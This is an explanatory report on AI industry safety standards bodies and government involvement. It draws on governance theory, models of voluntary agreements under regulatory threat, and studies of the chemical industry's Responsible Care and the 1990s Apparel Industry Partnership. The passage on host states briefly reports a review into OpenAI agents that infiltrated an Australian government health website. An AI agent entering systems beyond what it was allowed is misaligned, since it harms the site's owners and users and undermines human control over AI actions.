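# Government participation in multi-stakeholder industry bodies for AI safety: seeking or avoiding state involvement

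## What are these bodies, and what can a government do in them?

Companies in a risky line of business sometimes agree on shared safety rules before any law requires them to. They write a code of conduct and often set up an organisation to oversee it. They then have to decide whether they want a government involved. A government can found such a body, vote in it, fund it, supervise it or buy only from its members. Over the past three decades, clothing brands, oil and mining companies and private security firms have tried both involving governments and keeping them out, and AI developers now face the same decision.

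In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing ahead with an AI safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft White House executive order found too few backers among Trump's own officials. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) The details come from unnamed people, but OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that the big developers were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

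### Bodies and codes

A multi-stakeholder initiative is a standing body in which companies and at least one other group (campaigners, unions, universities or governments) jointly set or oversee rules for companies. In an industry consortium, only companies vote. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started in 2023, is a consortium because outsiders can advise it but only the companies make decisions.

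A code of conduct is a written set of commitments that companies adopt without any legal obligation to do so. One example is the accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, promising to "self-police", which Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) calls voluntary. The Dumfries House Principles for AI, which King Charles III presented at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, are another. They ask developers and deployers to "share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Someone has to interpret such commitments, hear complaints under them and revise them as the technology changes, and most disputes about government involvement are about who does this.

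A self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces rules for its own industry, in some cases under a public supervisor. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (Constellation Research, 2026) describes it as a private non-profit, funded by member fees, that makes and enforces rules for Wall Street, monitors the markets for insider trading, licenses professionals and resolves disputes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took FINRA as their model, but their enforcement plans were still unclear when the article was written. A body that could only publish standards would be closer to a consortium than to FINRA.

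Writers disagree about whether a body needs a government in it to count as multi-stakeholder. Brockmyer's *Global Standards in National Contexts* uses the term for partnerships between governments, civil society and the private sector, which excludes bodies made up only of companies and campaigners. That suits his subject, initiatives that try to make governments more transparent. The definition is less useful for deciding whether a body should include a government, because it already requires one.

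An outsider can't tell from the label "multi-stakeholder" who makes the decisions. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, studied international AI forums that describe themselves as multi-stakeholder and concluded that states still have the decisive say over the agenda, negotiation and implementation of non-binding commitments. He drew on public documents and his own attendance at UN debates and summits on military AI. States created most of these venues, so his conclusion may not apply to bodies founded by companies.

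### Seven roles for a government

- A convener calls the parties together to found a body or draft a code. This takes prestige more than legal power. King Charles cannot legislate, and The National reports that the principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system, yet executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon came to the launch.
- A voting member shares in the decisions. In the Alliance for Affordable Internet, a coalition that works for cheaper internet access, the public, private and civil-society members have equal shares of the vote, according to the Transnational Institute's *Multistakeholderism Initiatives*. Technical standards committees work somewhat differently, by consensus. The American National Standards Institute, in ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), invited government to join industry, academics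 and civil society on those terms.
- An observer attends without a vote. Officials learn what the companies are doing and can say what they think of it, but they do not own the result.
- A funder pays some of the costs. Donor governments were among the lead institutions of the Alliance for Affordable Internet, so the same state may well pay and vote.
- A buyer can make membership, or compliance with a code, a condition of its contracts. The White House budget office moved some way in this direction with a draft AI policy in November 2023, which included recommendations on risk in federal procurement, as Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) note in *Repurposing the Wheel*.
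- A supervisor oversees the private body, as the SEC does with FINRA. Governments can also skip the private body and supervise companies directly. Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI and propose a regulator to enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).
- A source of regulatory threat need not take part at all. It is enough that companies expect binding rules to follow if voluntary ones fail. California's governor supplied a fresh reason to expect them on 18 November 2026, when he released recommendations for state-set baseline standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown orders, as Random Lengths News reported in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

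Companies do not always oppose this last role. While planning a private standards body, Anthropic gave US lawmakers a draft bill. The bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

One government can hold several of these roles at once and can change them quickly, and the United States did both in 2026. In June Anthropic had to cut off access to its latest models after the Commerce Department invoked export controls, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. In July it looked as if Washington might become a supervisor.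 The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator like FINRA. By late September that plan had stalled, and the White House was hosting a voluntary accord.

Which government is involved also matters. While the federal administration mostly favoured voluntary safeguards, California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois had set annual independent audits to begin in 2028, as Tam explains in *United States*. The same company can therefore deal with the federal government as a convener and with California as a regulator. It may also deal with host states, the countries where it operates outside its home country. Australia is a host state for OpenAI. On the day the Australian government announced its AI law, it also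 published the recommendations of a review into OpenAI agents that had infiltrated a government health website.

A government's roles can conflict. An official who sits in a safety body as a colleague may hear about a near miss while working for the agency that could punish the company for it. Companies know this and may speak less freely when that official is in the room. A government that acts only as a buyer or funder has less of this problem, but it also learns less.

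### The governance triangle

In a 2009 essay, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal proposed comparing such bodies by placing them in a triangle, with states at one corner, firms at another and civil society (mainly campaigning groups and unions) at the third. A scheme that one group runs alone goes in that group's corner, a scheme that two groups run together goes along the edge between them, and a scheme that all three run goes in the middle.

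Abbott and Snidal expect mixtures because they think good rule-making takes four things: independence from the companies being regulated, representativeness, expertise, and the capacity to run inspections and maintain an office. Firms know their own business and can pay for an office, but they are not independent, because the rules apply to them. Campaigners are independent and may speak for the people at risk, but they seldom know what happens inside a factory or an AI laboratory. Capable states come closest to having all four, but even they often lack the technical knowledge, and they have little reach beyond their borders.

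Here are five bodies, placed roughly by who takes the decisions:

| Body | Who decides | Place on the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (AI safety) | AI companies | Firm corner |
| FINRA (US securities trading) | A private board, under the SEC | Edge between states and firms |
| Global Network Initiative (privacy and free expression online) | Companies, human rights groups, academics and investors | Edge between firms and civil society |
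| International Code of Conduct Association (private security) | Governments, security companies and civil society groups | Middle |
| Kimberley Process (rough diamonds) | Governments, with industry and campaigners as observers | Near the state corner |

Classifying bodies by who attends rather than who decides would move the Kimberley Process towards the middle, because the diamond industry and campaigners do much of its practical work.

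The triangle records who governs a body, so it misses a government that only convened the body, buys from its members or frightens them into joining. The Fair Labor Association, which monitors working conditions in clothing factories, has no government among its voting members and would sit on the edge between firms and civil society, but it grew out of talks that the Clinton White House convened. Abbott and Snidal knew of this problem and put "the shadow of the state" in their essay's subtitle. Companies deciding whether to seek or avoid state involvement therefore need to consider both a body's place on the triangle and the list of roles.

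### How often do states take part?

Oliver Westerwinter's *Transnational public-private governance initiatives in world politics* (2019) has the largest count, with 636 institutions in which states or intergovernmental organisations work with business and civil society on problems that cross borders. They were founded between 1885 and 2017, and their number has grown fast since the late 1990s.

Governments take part in nearly all the initiatives in this dataset because Westerwinter included only those with a state or an intergovernmental organisation. The Global Network Initiative, which has neither, would not qualify. The data therefore cannot be used to calculate what share of all company codes involve a government. An initiative could also qualify with the World Bank and no individual state. Participation is a broad category that covers funding, joint projects and observer seats as well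 as votes.

The dataset is better evidence of the number and variety of public-private initiatives. In 2017, 567 of the initiatives were running, and 375 intergovernmental organisations took part in at least one of them, the World Bank and the European Union most often. Global Challenges lists 74 initiatives on human rights, 60 on science and technology and 38 on labour, but only three on private security. That leaves very few cases to generalise from in the security industry, even though it has one of the best-known codes with governments as members. *The global governance of international development* (Reinsberg and Westerwinter, 2019) found that partnerships of this type mostly produce output that is not legally binding, even when states are formally involved.

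MSI Integrity's *Introducing the MSI Database* presents a smaller collection that is closer to the standard-setting bodies discussed here. It contains 45 transnational initiatives that set standards for companies and governments on a range of human rights. Westerwinter's count of 636 is higher mostly because it uses a broader definition, which includes bodies such as the Global Fund that pay for the treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria and do not write rules for an industry.

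States also choose what they join. *Who Joins?* (2019), a conference paper on the same kind of initiative, argues that democracies have more reason to take part, because domestic groups want a seat and because these initiatives give democratic governments a bargaining advantage. In Westerwinter's data, the European Union appears more often in initiatives with many participants and a developed organisation. This can mislead anyone comparing bodies with and without governments. If officials prefer bodies that are already large and well run, those bodies may last longer for reasons unrelated to the officials' involvement.

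### Three yardsticks

Agility is how fast a body adopts its first rules and revises them. It is measured in months, from the first meeting to the first adopted rules and from a proposed change to its adoption. Government rule-making sets a slow baseline. Speakers at a workshop that Narayanan and colleagues wrote up said the US workplace safety agency's seven-stage procedure can take 10 to 12 years to produce a new standard. The Dumfries House Principles took about three months from the first summit in September 2026 to their launch in December. These two figures aren't really comparable. Speed has to be compared between rules of similar strictness, because a statement that binds nobody is much easier to write than a rule backed by fines.

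It also helps to define the start and end points when measuring how quickly a body works. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing their standards body before 12 September 2026 and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Launching on time would show only that they can found an organisation quickly, so the end point is when the body adopts rules.

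A body has legitimacy when outside observers and the people its rules affect accept its right to set those rules. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, where people accept a body because the right groups took part and had a fair say, from output legitimacy, where they accept it because it gets results, such as fewer injuries or fewer dangerous releases. A consortium of engineers might get good results without giving other groups a fair say, while a forum that includes every interest can end up agreeing only on things that change nobody's conduct.

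Participation is the easier of the two to observe, because one can see who joined, who refused, who left and what reasons they gave. Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026, while the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The reasons matter more than the names. A union that leaves because the rules are too weak damages a body's claim to speak for workers, but a company leaving because they are too strict may be a sign that the rules constrain what companies do. Some objections cannot be answered by looking at who joined. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan for legal oversight "regulatory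 capture" because large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance and start-ups could not.

The results of an industry code are harder to see. Audits, complaints and incident reports give some evidence, but the companies often control it, and nobody can observe how the same industry would have behaved without the code. Reported incidents may fall because products are safer or because companies report less.

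Durability is whether a body and its obligations outlast changes of government, the loss of members and scandal. The plainest test is whether, after a change of government in a participating state, the body still exists and its members still owe what they promised. To count as existing, it must do more than keep a name and a website; it must still revise its rules, hear complaints and be able to expel a member. Pressure from officials with no statute behind it tends not to be durable. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who regard "presidential regulation" of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI faced in June 2026 as less stable than a statute. Most bodies for frontier AI date from 2023 or later and have existed through few elections, so longer-term evidence on durability has to come from labour, human rights and security.

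## Does the prospect of regulation make voluntary codes work?

Economists think a company would accept a costly safety rule that no law requires because it expects a law that would cost more. If this is right, Australia's planned AI law and California's recommendations could change what companies do before either binds anyone. The same reasoning gives grounds for suspicion, because a company may adopt a code to prevent the law from passing. A company that signs under pressure can also ignore the code once the pressure eases, so evidence that the threat of regulation gets companies to sign doesn't show that it improves safety.

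### How much a threat can buy

The standard model comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator negotiates with one firm over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a mandate, and the firm puts the chance of that at p. The firm therefore compares the certain cost of the code with the expected cost of holding out, and accepts if

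cost of the code ≤ p × cost of the mandate.

Suppose the mandate would cost the firm 100. If the firm puts the probability of the mandate, p, at 0.4, it will accept a code costing up to 40. At p = 0.1, it will accept one costing only up to 10. Because p is the firm's own estimate, a bluff works for as long as the firm believes it, and a government that fully intends to legislate gets nothing from a firm that doesn't believe it will.

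A code costing 40% as much as the mandate can deliver more than 40% of the safety, because the first improvements are usually the cheapest. Suppose the mandate requires 100 units of effort and costs rise with the square of effort, so that half the effort costs a quarter as much. A code costing 40% as much as the mandate would then cover about 63 units, and one costing 10% as much would cover about 32. Even a weak threat of regulation can therefore get the cheap measures done, so a code full of sensible cheap measures is weak evidence that its signatories would accept an expensive one.

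The regulator also has a minimum it will accept, because agreeing to a code means giving up the chance of a mandate. If each unit of effort is worth 2 to the public, the mandate is worth 200 and costs 100, for a net gain of 100. A 40% chance of that gain is worth 40, which a code matches at about 23 units of effort. Both sides prefer any code between 23 and 63 units to waiting, and where they settle in that range depends on their bargaining power. If the chance of a mandate is only 10%, the range falls to between 5 and 32 units.

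These numbers are only an illustration, but they fit the general results of an earlier working paper. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) showed that with a single firm, some mutually beneficial agreement always exists. The firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the agreed cut can reach the level that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

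The firm makes this comparison when it signs. If an election then lowers p from 0.4 to 0.1, a code that costs 40 protects the firm from an expected cost of only 10, and the firm has every reason to let the code lapse unless leaving would hurt it in some other way. The basic model leaves this out because it assumes the firm keeps the agreement. This may be the biggest problem for real codes, and it is the main reason to doubt that obligations backed only by a threat will last.

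Companies can also influence p. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the chance of a law depends on a lobbying contest between environmentalists and polluters. In the example above, a firm that could lobby p down from 0.4 to 0.1 would reduce the most it might have to concede from 40 to 10, so it could reasonably spend up to 30 on lobbyists. The agreement in that model still leaves society better off. But anyone using the size of the threat to predict how strict a code will be should account for companies' efforts to reduce that threat.

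### Free riders

When a whole industry is threatened with regulation, each company would like the others to do the work of avoiding it. Segerson and Miceli found that this makes a voluntary agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, asked whether it makes one impossible, and began with an example simple enough to work out by hand.

Two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16, and will tax every unit at $4 if the firms miss the target. If both join a voluntary scheme, each cuts to 8. If only one joins, it has to cut to 6, because the other still emits 10. For a stricter target of 12 units, the tax would have to be $8, and a lone joiner would have to cut to 2.

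| What the firms do | Profits with a target of 16 units | Profits with a target of 12 units |
|---|---|---|
| Both join | $96 each | $84 each |
| One joins | $84 for the joiner, $100 for the other | $36 for the joiner, $100 for the other |
| Neither joins and both pay the tax | $64 each | $36 each |

With the target of 16, a firm does best by staying out if its rival joins ($100 rather than $96) and by joining if its rival stays out ($84 rather than the $64 it would keep under the tax). So one firm joins, the other free-rides, and the industry still meets the target. This is wasteful, because one firm makes expensive cuts while the other makes none. With the target of 12, a lone joiner earns no more than it would under the tax, so both firms may well stay out and the scheme can fail. Dawson and Segerson extend the example to any number of firms and find that a scheme can generally succeed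 when only some of them join.

This is encouraging for industry codes, but it depends on the regulator having a single total to measure and on one firm being able to make up for another's shortfall. Neither condition holds well for frontier AI. A developer that tests its models twice as thoroughly does not make up for a competitor's reckless release. Leaving one capable laboratory out of an AI code therefore weakens it more than leaving one factory out weakens a pollution agreement.

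### Codes adopted to keep a law away

In Segerson and Miceli's model, the regulator negotiates the code and can refuse a weak one. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) considered companies that choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily before consumers decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter law. Organising is expensive, so the companies only have to cut enough pollution to make lobbying not worth the expense.

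Suppose, for example, that a law would be worth 100 to campaigners and winning it would cost them 60. A code worth slightly more than the difference, 40, would be enough to stop them campaigning. If winning would cost more than 100, the companies need not offer anything. If it would cost only 5, they would have to offer just over 95, and might prefer to risk losing in the legislature. Pre-emptive codes should therefore appear when campaigners are organised enough to worry companies but still find a campaign expensive.

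In the full model, campaigners come out ahead when a code pre-empts a law, because they remain free to lobby and choose not to only when the code leaves them better off than a fight would. Maxwell and colleagues warn that subsidising consumer groups could backfire by making pre-emption too expensive for companies to attempt. Their conclusion depends on people being able to judge what a code is worth. If a code looks stronger than it is, the public may give up a law and get very little in return.

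Experiments suggest a real danger that voluntary codes will weaken support for regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials were told about voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. These survey responses may not predict how legislators would vote. Still, the result gives companies a motive largely unrelated to safety for getting the whole industry to join, which observers tend to praise.

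Trying to pre-empt a law can also hurt the company. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, point out that a firm's voluntary efforts reveal that it can comply easily. If a law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from that firm than from its dirtier rivals. A company that expects the law regardless may therefore prefer to keep quiet about how much it could do.

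### Other reasons to keep a promise

Political scientists often speak of the "shadow of hierarchy", a phrase associated with Fritz Scharpf. "Hierarchy" here means the state's power to decide a matter by command, and private parties negotiate in its shadow when they know the state could use that power. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert applied the idea in 2008 to voluntary agreements in the European plastics and paper industries, where the prospect of legislation helped persuade companies to negotiate. The idea is broader than Segerson and Miceli's inequality because it also covers what happens after companies sign a code, when the state can monitor it, judge it a failure and intervene.

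The threat of regulation gives companies little reason to follow a voluntary code if the government lacks the expertise to write a rule or the votes to pass one. Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse have discussed this problem in countries with weak governments. Private rules are most needed where the state cannot regulate, but the state can also do least there to make companies follow them. A rich country can be in the same position in a new technical field if the companies employ most of the people who understand it.

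Some codes start with little threat of legislation. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) contrast Japan and Europe, where regulators use the threat of stricter rules to encourage voluntary programmes, with industry programmes that aim to repair a damaged image after a disaster. Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski's theory of "green clubs" explains why companies might join such a programme. In return for the extra effort that the code requires, members share a good reputation that they can keep outsiders from enjoying.

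A club of this kind has to stop members from benefiting from its name without meeting its standards. Prakash and Potoski compare clubs by whether they use outside audits, publish the results and punish members who fail to comply. Their main case was ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. They reported that certified American facilities spent less time in breach of air-pollution law than similar uncertified ones. Because certification is voluntary, better-run plants may be more likely to seek it. Prakash and Potoski adjusted for this statistically, but no adjustment can capture everything that makes a plant well run.

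Sometimes a whole industry shares a reputation, and a club that protects only its members' good name isn't enough. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied how an accident at one American chemical company harmed the others. This harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the companies founded a self-regulatory body. That gives companies a strong motive to found one, but the motive would be just as strong if the body calmed the public without making any plant safer.

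A government can make membership of an industry body more attractive without running the body, for example by inspecting members less often or buying only from them. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal call this indirect steering "orchestration". In a 2009 article, they distinguished directive orchestration, in which the state uses its authority (for example, by recognising only codes that meet minimum conditions), from facilitative orchestration, in which it offers money, expertise or publicity. They thought governments and international organisations were doing too little of either.

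Legal scholars have since brought similar ideas to AI. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that private, voluntary standards are the best available way to govern AI, even though nobody has to follow them and companies may capture the committees that write them. They think careful design and strategic government support can keep those problems manageable. They point partly to the success of private standards for the internet and mobile phones. But phone makers have an immediate reason to follow network standards, because a phone that doesn't meet them can't connect. AI safety standards lack this incentive, since a developer that skips a safety test saves money and may never suffer for it.

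### Responsible Care

Researchers have tested Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, more thoroughly than any other. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created the code and made it compulsory for all members. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public sees as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

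Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. They specified what companies should do but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without setting an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded itself once a year and its chief executive signed the form, but nobody from outside checked the grades. A decade after the launch, the association had not expelled a single member for failing to meet the requirements, and one of its own board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

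In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used federal emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members at any time, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

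Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small. At the firm level it was 0.045 points a year, on a scale where annual changes typically varied by about 0.4, and at the facility level it was 0.021 points. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so it would be misleading to credit a code with every improvement made while it was in force.

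Self-selection weakens the comparison. Members were larger and better known than other firms, and they were dirtier than their competitors to begin with, so they might have improved slowly even if they hadn't joined. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, in effect by looking at those that joined or left during the period, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Few firms had switched, so this stricter test relied on little data. It shows no sign of a benefit, but it doesn't establish that the code did harm.

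Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, separated the effect of joining Responsible Care from the reasons for joining by using the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict membership. Companies join as a whole, but pollution happens plant by plant, so local pressure on a company's factory in New Jersey may push the company into the programme without directly changing what its factory in Louisiana emits. In a working version of the paper covering 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect on pollution per employee ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. They could attribute a significant reduction to the programme in only about 1% of the participating plants.

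The published study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), expanded the sample to 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised pollution intensity by about 15%. The smaller sample had shown no detectable effect, so the exact figure may not be reliable. The method also assumes that a company which learns to cut pollution at one plant doesn't apply the lesson at its others. But two research teams using different methods looked for a reduction in pollution, and neither found one.

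The effect on accidents seems to have been different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar approach on 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely. A plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company and publicly embarrasses the whole industry, while a slow rise in emissions does neither. If so, a code without penalties can work where members already have strong reasons of their own to avoid the harm, and it should work least well on harms that outsiders bear and cannot easily see.

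All this evidence concerns the early programme. When Lenox presented the findings again in 2002, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's view later softened. He reported in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that participants had become more likely to run environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste, and that the initiative had raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern. Higher share prices benefit shareholders but are not evidence either way about emissions.

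From 2005 the association required every member to obtain certification from an outside auditor. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in accidents at members' facilities after 2005 with the change at other companies' facilities, and found no statistically significant effect on average.

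That result will disappoint anyone who hoped auditors would supply what Responsible Care lacked, but it has several possible explanations. Serious accidents are rare, so even a useful reform might not show up in the figures. Companies knew the requirement was coming and may have improved before it took effect. Auditors also certify management systems, so a plant with good paperwork but old valves may pass. This is still a cleaner test than the earlier ones because certification applied to every member, so companies could not opt into it individually, though they could still choose whether to belong to the association.

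### Do bodies with campaigners in them do better?

Companies ran Responsible Care by themselves. Bodies that include campaigners and unions have more claim to independence. In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), MSI Integrity reviewed 40 of these bodies, all of which set international human rights standards for business. It concluded that such bodies are not effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or getting redress for victims. It found that the people whose rights were at stake rarely had a real place in governing them, and that monitoring and complaint procedures were mostly too weak to rely on. MSI Integrity did see value in them as places where companies and critics learn from each other and build trust.

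Defenders of these initiatives reply that the review holds them to a standard meant for courts and labour inspectorates. Few of the initiatives ever claimed to replace the state, and in many of the places where they work the state is absent or is itself the abuser. Defenders also object to a single verdict on bodies as different as a palm-oil certifier and a forum on internet privacy. Both objections are fair, but the first concedes that the initiatives are no substitute for state enforcement. This weakens the case of companies that cite their membership when they argue that further regulation is unnecessary, since a body that cannot secure redress gives little reason to leave the law as it is.

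MSI Integrity's review is limited in a different way from the chemical studies, because it did not compare member companies with similar companies outside the initiatives. It examined how the initiatives were designed and what results they could show. This can show that an initiative has no credible way of detecting abuses, but not how many abuses there would have been without it. The review also does not isolate the effect of having a government on the board.

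### Threat, surveillance and coercion

"Government pressure" can mean the prospect of a future law, current inspections, or a penalty under an existing law. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel separated some of these in a 2010 study of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some facilities had promised to police themselves under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which of these facilities later complied better with the law.

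Companies were more likely to keep the promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. This doesn't contradict Segerson and Miceli's model, which is about why firms agree to a code. A firm that signs because an official has singled it out may do only enough to satisfy the official. Some evidence suggests that a more general threat affects how firms behave as well as whether they sign. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was, and found lower toxic releases in American states where more people were members. Nationally, releases of 17 chemicals that were then unregulated fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992.

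Both findings have selection problems. Regulators tend to threaten companies they already distrust, and Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor records were less likely to follow through. They matched and adjusted for past behaviour, but officials may know things about a plant that aren't in the data. People in conservation groups also complain to local newspapers, sue and choose what to buy, so companies in those states may have been responding to this pressure more than to the prospect of a law. Federal law also began requiring companies to publish their toxic releases in 1987, just as the decline began. There is a reasonably good case that threats lead companies to adopt codes, but a much weaker one that threats make companies comply with them. AI companies' uneven record on their 2023 commitments to the White House does not strengthen the weaker case.

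The evidence for surveillance is better. In Short and Toffel's study, facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. Inspectors go where they expect trouble, which would tend to hide the benefit of inspection, although a plant with many problems also has more room to improve. Who does the inspecting also seems to matter. The inspectors in this study were public officials who could start a case, whereas the private auditors of Responsible Care made no measurable difference to accidents. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate and punish. As a contrast, they cited the nuclear operators' institute, whose members knew that a federal regulator backed it. This condition is hard to meet for an AI safety body, because a government has to hire people who can understand what they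 are inspecting and give them a legal right to see it.

Toffel, Short and Melissa Ouellet published the most relevant study on coercion in 2015. They used audits from many countries of factories that had to follow the labour codes of the multinational companies they supplied. Factories followed the codes better in countries with strict labour law, a free press and active participation in the treaties of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. They also followed them better when the companies they supplied came from countries with wealthy and socially conscious consumers.

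Those factories were not randomly assigned to countries. Cautious brands may choose suppliers in well-governed places, and richer countries tend to have better managers and newer buildings as well as stricter laws. Labour codes and labour laws also share many requirements, such as limits on working hours and a ban on child labour. A factory in a country with strong inspectors may therefore pass its audit because it is obeying the law, not because of the code.

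## What happens when a government starts the body?

A government can convene a body and then leave the members to run it. The Clinton White House did this in 1996, when it asked clothing companies, unions and campaigners to write rules against sweatshops. A German minister did something similar in 2014, but his ministry stayed on as a member and paid for the secretariat. The two cases support only part of the common suspicion that government convening produces faster but weaker agreements, because officials want an agreement to announce and care less about what is in it.

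### The White House and the sweatshops

In August 1995 investigators found more than 70 people working behind barbed wire in a clothing factory in El Monte, California, in what President Clinton later called virtual slavery. In 1996 campaigners linked a clothing line sold under the name of the television presenter Kathie Lee Gifford to child labour at a factory in Honduras. By that summer some members of Congress had introduced a bill to make manufacturers and retailers liable for conditions at their contractors, according to a chronology in ITCILO's *Apparel Industry Partnership's Agreement*.

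The White House preferred to try negotiation first. Gene Sperling, Clinton's economic adviser, said in *Press Briefing by Gene Sperling, National Economic Advisor* (White House, 1997) that a fight over legislation would have set companies, unions and campaigners against each other. The bill might also have failed. Republicans controlled Congress, and the Washington Post editorial *Better Than Sweatshops* (1997) observed that in many areas they had left Clinton little choice but to act from his own office. Companies therefore had reason to think a mandate unlikely, and in that case Segerson and Miceli's model would predict a code made up mostly of low-cost measures.

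On 2 August 1996 President Clinton appeared in the Rose Garden with executives from Nike, Liz Claiborne, Patagonia and other companies, after meeting them and leaders of union, consumer, human rights and religious groups. The companies promised to take further steps towards decent conditions in the factories that made their goods, and to find ways of telling shoppers about it. They had at most six months to report back, according to the White House's *Remarks by the President in Apparel Industry Partnership Statement* (1996). The group became the Apparel Industry Partnership. Competitors who agree on terms of production risk breaking antitrust law, so the administration also gave the 18 members some legal reassurance. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Approves Proposal by Group of Garment and Athletic Shoe* (1996) announced that they could hold preliminary talks on voluntary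 labour standards.

The partnership presented its workplace code on 14 April 1997, a little over eight months after the Rose Garden event and about ten weeks late. The code set a minimum working age of 15 (14 where local law allowed), recognised the right to join a union and bargain collectively, and normally limited the compulsory working week to 60 hours. Factories had to pay the local minimum wage or the industry's prevailing wage, whichever was higher. Sperling argued that even this rule, which sounds like little more than a promise to obey the law, could help because many sweatshops did not obey it. He said that paying workers what they were already legally owed could sometimes raise their wages by 20% to 40%.

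Even these terms had opponents. A few days before the ceremony, the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that trade groups objected to the overtime limits and that one company on the panel refused to support additional monitoring. White House officials became more involved in the last week. According to Sperling, they most wanted an association with labour, human rights and consumer representatives on its board, because the public would not trust inspectors who answered only to the companies that had hired them. If his account is accurate, the government's intervention strengthened the bargain.

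But it did not come with a penalty. At the same briefing, a reporter asked whether the administration would renew trade preferences for Indonesia, where Nike's contractors had factories. Withdrawing the preferences would have put real pressure on the contractors, but Sperling was not prepared to answer. Another reporter asked about Wal-Mart, which sold Gifford's clothes and had not joined the agreement. Sperling hoped that companies outside the agreement would come under "a certain amount of pressure" to join.

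### A deal among nine of the eighteen

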